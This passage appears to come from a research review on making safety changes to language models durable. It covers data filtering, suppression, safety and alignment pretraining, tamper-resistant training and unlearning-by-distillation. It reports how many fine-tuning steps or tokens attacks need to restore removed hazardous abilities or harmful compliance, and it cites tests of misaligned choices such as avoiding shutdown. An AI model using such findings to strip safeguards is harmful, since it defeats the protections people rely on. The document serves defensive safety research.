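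A filter can also remove single words and phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They replaced medical tokens in the training data with a blank marker and kept the rest of each document. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computation.

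Unlearning tries to remove an ability after pretraining. In a comparison with token filtering, the unlearned model regained its medical ability with one-thirteenth as many fine-tuning tokens as the token-filtered model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. Losses are relative to the unfiltered model, and higher is worse.

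| Method | Tokens to recover (millions) | Change in general loss | Change in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression made recovery 20 times slower than filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. It also removed some knowledge of biology, though less than token filtering or unlearning did. However, recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining.

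All four figures are far below the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, partly because the tests differ. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and format without learning many facts. The smaller unfiltered model was also trained on only about 21 billion tokens, so the filtered models had less to learn to match it. The twentyfold ratio is therefore more informative than the token counts, but no one has shown that it holds for larger models or for dangerous knowledge.

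### Conduct taught during pretraining

Filtering seems to work less well for preventing a kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests does not depend on precise knowledge. A model that has never read an insult can still learn to write one quickly because it already has the necessary words and grammar.

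Safety pretraining keeps much of the harmful subject matter but changes how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for instance, a language model rewrites a troubling passage as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why certain ideas are sensitive. It turns other harmful passages into requests followed by refusals. The model trained on this text learns about the subject and how to respond to it at the same time.

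Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on safe text, adding the rewritten material and refusals from the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Before any post-training, the models that had seen only safe text were the least safe, and those given the added material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest.

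The researchers then gave each model ordinary safety training, followed by one pass through a set of school mathematics problems. In their summary they report that starts at 20% to 60% held up best, but in their detailed results the best start was 0% or 20%, so only 20% fits both. Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average scores were 37.2% for a start at 0% and 35.6% for a start at 60%. But models that started later also saw less safety material, so the experiment varies the amount as well as the timing.

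Alignment pretraining tries to influence how a model expects AI systems to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented articles, stories and lectures to the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. These additions made up about 1% of the text and showed AI systems choosing well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then described situations to the model and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

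| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices (%) | Misaligned choices on topics with no invented documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect lasted through supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens and DPO on 270,000 pairs. After this training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

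That is a lot of later training, but it was not designed to reverse the behaviour. Its safety data dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous requests, not with situations such as avoiding shutdown. A model that keeps its behaviour through billions of tokens on other subjects can still lose it after a hundred examples of the opposite. The model pretrained on extra stories of misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary model after the same post-training, so the effects of pretraining do not simply carry over.

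### Hardening a finished model

Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model and tries to make later fine-tuning work badly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR. It has two levels. In the inner level, the developer plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to restore the unwanted ability. In the outer level, the developer changes the original weights so that this attack would have left a safer model. Training minimises

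a × E[ L_safe( attack(θ) ) ] + b × L_keep(θ),

where θ is the weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over several kinds of attack. L_safe measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and L_keep measures the loss of ordinary ability. The constants a and b set the balance.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result 64 steps later would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

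The choice of L_safe made a large difference. When the researchers trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, but the attack then recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain about the unwanted subject obstructed the whole attack. Hardening still aims for minimal change, because L_keep includes a term that holds the model's internal signals on ordinary text close to their starting values.

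A toy example shows how hardening could slow an attack. Suppose each fine-tuning step closes 10% of the remaining gap between the model and the unwanted ability. Making the gap ten times wider delays recovery by only 22 steps. If hardening instead makes each step close only 1% of the gap, recovery takes about ten times as many steps, but the ability still comes back.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The test questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

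| Subject | Accuracy with no defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Earlier unlearning methods scored between 61% and 66% on biosecurity after the same attacks. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, and it was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, the hardened model gave harmful answers 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

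Later evaluations were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues report that two other teams found TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. *TamperBench* tested 21 open models, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one using TAR. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully and usefully the model complied. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack on it, counting only attacks that preserved at least 90% of its general-knowledge score.

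*TamperBench* also cites a review of the field which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers report several hundred for the best ones. Part of the problem is that a defender can train against only a limited set of attacks. TAR's developers found it weaker against some attacks that differed from those used in training.

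### Removing an ability and rebuilding the model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) distinguished what a model does from what it could quickly learn to do. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was close to zero. They also trained a third, randomly initialised model to copy the English-only model.

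All three models now had nearly the same outputs. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The network that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division.

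In practice, developers do not have a model to copy that completely lacks the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the ability with ordinary unlearning, then trained a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model on unlabelled text. The fresh network learned the suppressed model's behaviour but mostly did not pick up the ability hidden inside it. In some tests it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method worked less well when the unlearning had been poor, partly because the suppressed model still showed some of the ability.

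Training a fresh network costs almost as much as pretraining, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one. Their method, UNDO, sets

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise,

and then trains the damaged network to imitate the suppressed model. At an α of 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. With α and β both at 1, the network starts from scratch.

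More damage made the unlearning more durable but took longer to repair. For Korean, the gain in durability was roughly proportional to the computation spent, and even an α of 0.2 helped, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

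These figures come from very small models and at most 500 steps of relearning. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing open model, UNDO slowed the return of knowledge about biological and cyber threats, but the general-knowledge score fell by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original pretraining.

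### Distance, absence or timing

One possible reason some changes last is that moving the model further makes its behaviour more durable, which is the last premise of the argument against minimal change. UNDO seems to support this, because larger values of α both move the weights further and slow relearning.

But a large change to the weights cannot by itself keep an unwanted ability from returning. Shuffling the order of the neurons in each layer, and rearranging their connections to match, changes many weights greatly. The network still computes the same outputs, though, and ordinary fine-tuning restores the ability in the same number of steps as before. UNDO's large changes probably help because they destroy the mechanisms behind the ability, and the repair then rebuilds only the abilities that the suppressed model still shows.

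How much training changes a model's outputs doesn't explain how durable the change is either. In the Korean experiment, three models relearned Korean at very different speeds, even though their outputs were so similar that a KL penalty would have been nearly the same for all three.

Whether a model lacks the underlying ability explains more of the results. Filtered models were durable and networks rebuilt from scratch relearned slowly because they lacked the ability. The model that had only learned to behave as if it knew no Korean still had it, so it relearned quickly. This does not explain why suppression during pretraining made medical knowledge harder to acquire than filtering alone did, and Glarou and Jaggi do not yet know the reason.

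Early training may matter mainly because it can prevent an ability from forming, but starting earlier within pretraining does not always make a change more durable. In a model with 521 million parameters, suppression from the start made recovery 13.5 times slower than with filtering alone, and suppression over only the last 40% of pretraining made it 16.0 times slower. The late start did more damage to biology, though, raising loss by 1.02 compared with 0.70. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their invented documents by adding them only in the last 10% of training. Rebuilding can be about as durable as filtering, even though it begins after pretraining has finished.

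This explanation is harder to apply to refusals. A developer can keep a model from learning the facts needed for a dangerous experiment, but a model that follows instructions and writes fluently already has most of what it needs to comply with a harmful request. Even a fresh network that had never seen a compliant answer might learn to give one from a few examples. The strongest durability results are for knowledge and skills, and none of these methods has been shown to make refusals or values comparably durable.

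### What durability costs

The table lists the longest later training in each experiment alongside the method's downsides. The tests differ too much to use the table to rank the methods.

| Method | Later training | Ability lost | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Resisted 10,000 steps on the missing subject | None found on unrelated tests | A new pretraining run |
| Suppression during pretraining | Recovered after 2.09 million tokens | Some biology | A new pretraining run with extra steps |
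| Stories of aligned AI | Lasted through ordinary post-training | Up to 4 points on general tests | About 20,000 GPU hours per run, or less if added late |
| TAR | Mostly resisted 500 steps in its developers' tests, but did worse in later ones | 10.6 points of general knowledge | Many simulated attacks |
| UNDO, strongest setting | Relearned over 500 steps about as slowly as a filtered model | Up to about 5% of wanted performance | 60% to 80% of retraining |

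Filtering pretraining data adds little to the cost of a run that a developer was already planning, but it is very expensive as a way to repair a finished model, because the model has to be pretrained again. Rebuilding a model through distillation is also expensive as a repair, but suppressing an ability first would add little to the cost for developers who already use distillation.

Mistakes take longer to fix when they are made in pretraining. A classifier that wrongly flags useful biology removes it from the training text, and a developer using active suppression may also train the model against it. Repairing this properly could take another pretraining run. Restoring missing facts is still easier than removing a bad habit, because the developer can fine-tune the facts back in or supply them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could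 give trusted users access to a database of the filtered material.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how one training run can produce both a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. Developers can train the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small set of weights, then delete those weights before releasing the restricted version.

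Hardening slows any training in the protected direction, including the developer's own, so a mistaken refusal would be harder to correct too.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can also be harder to control on that subject. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have difficulty teaching them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.
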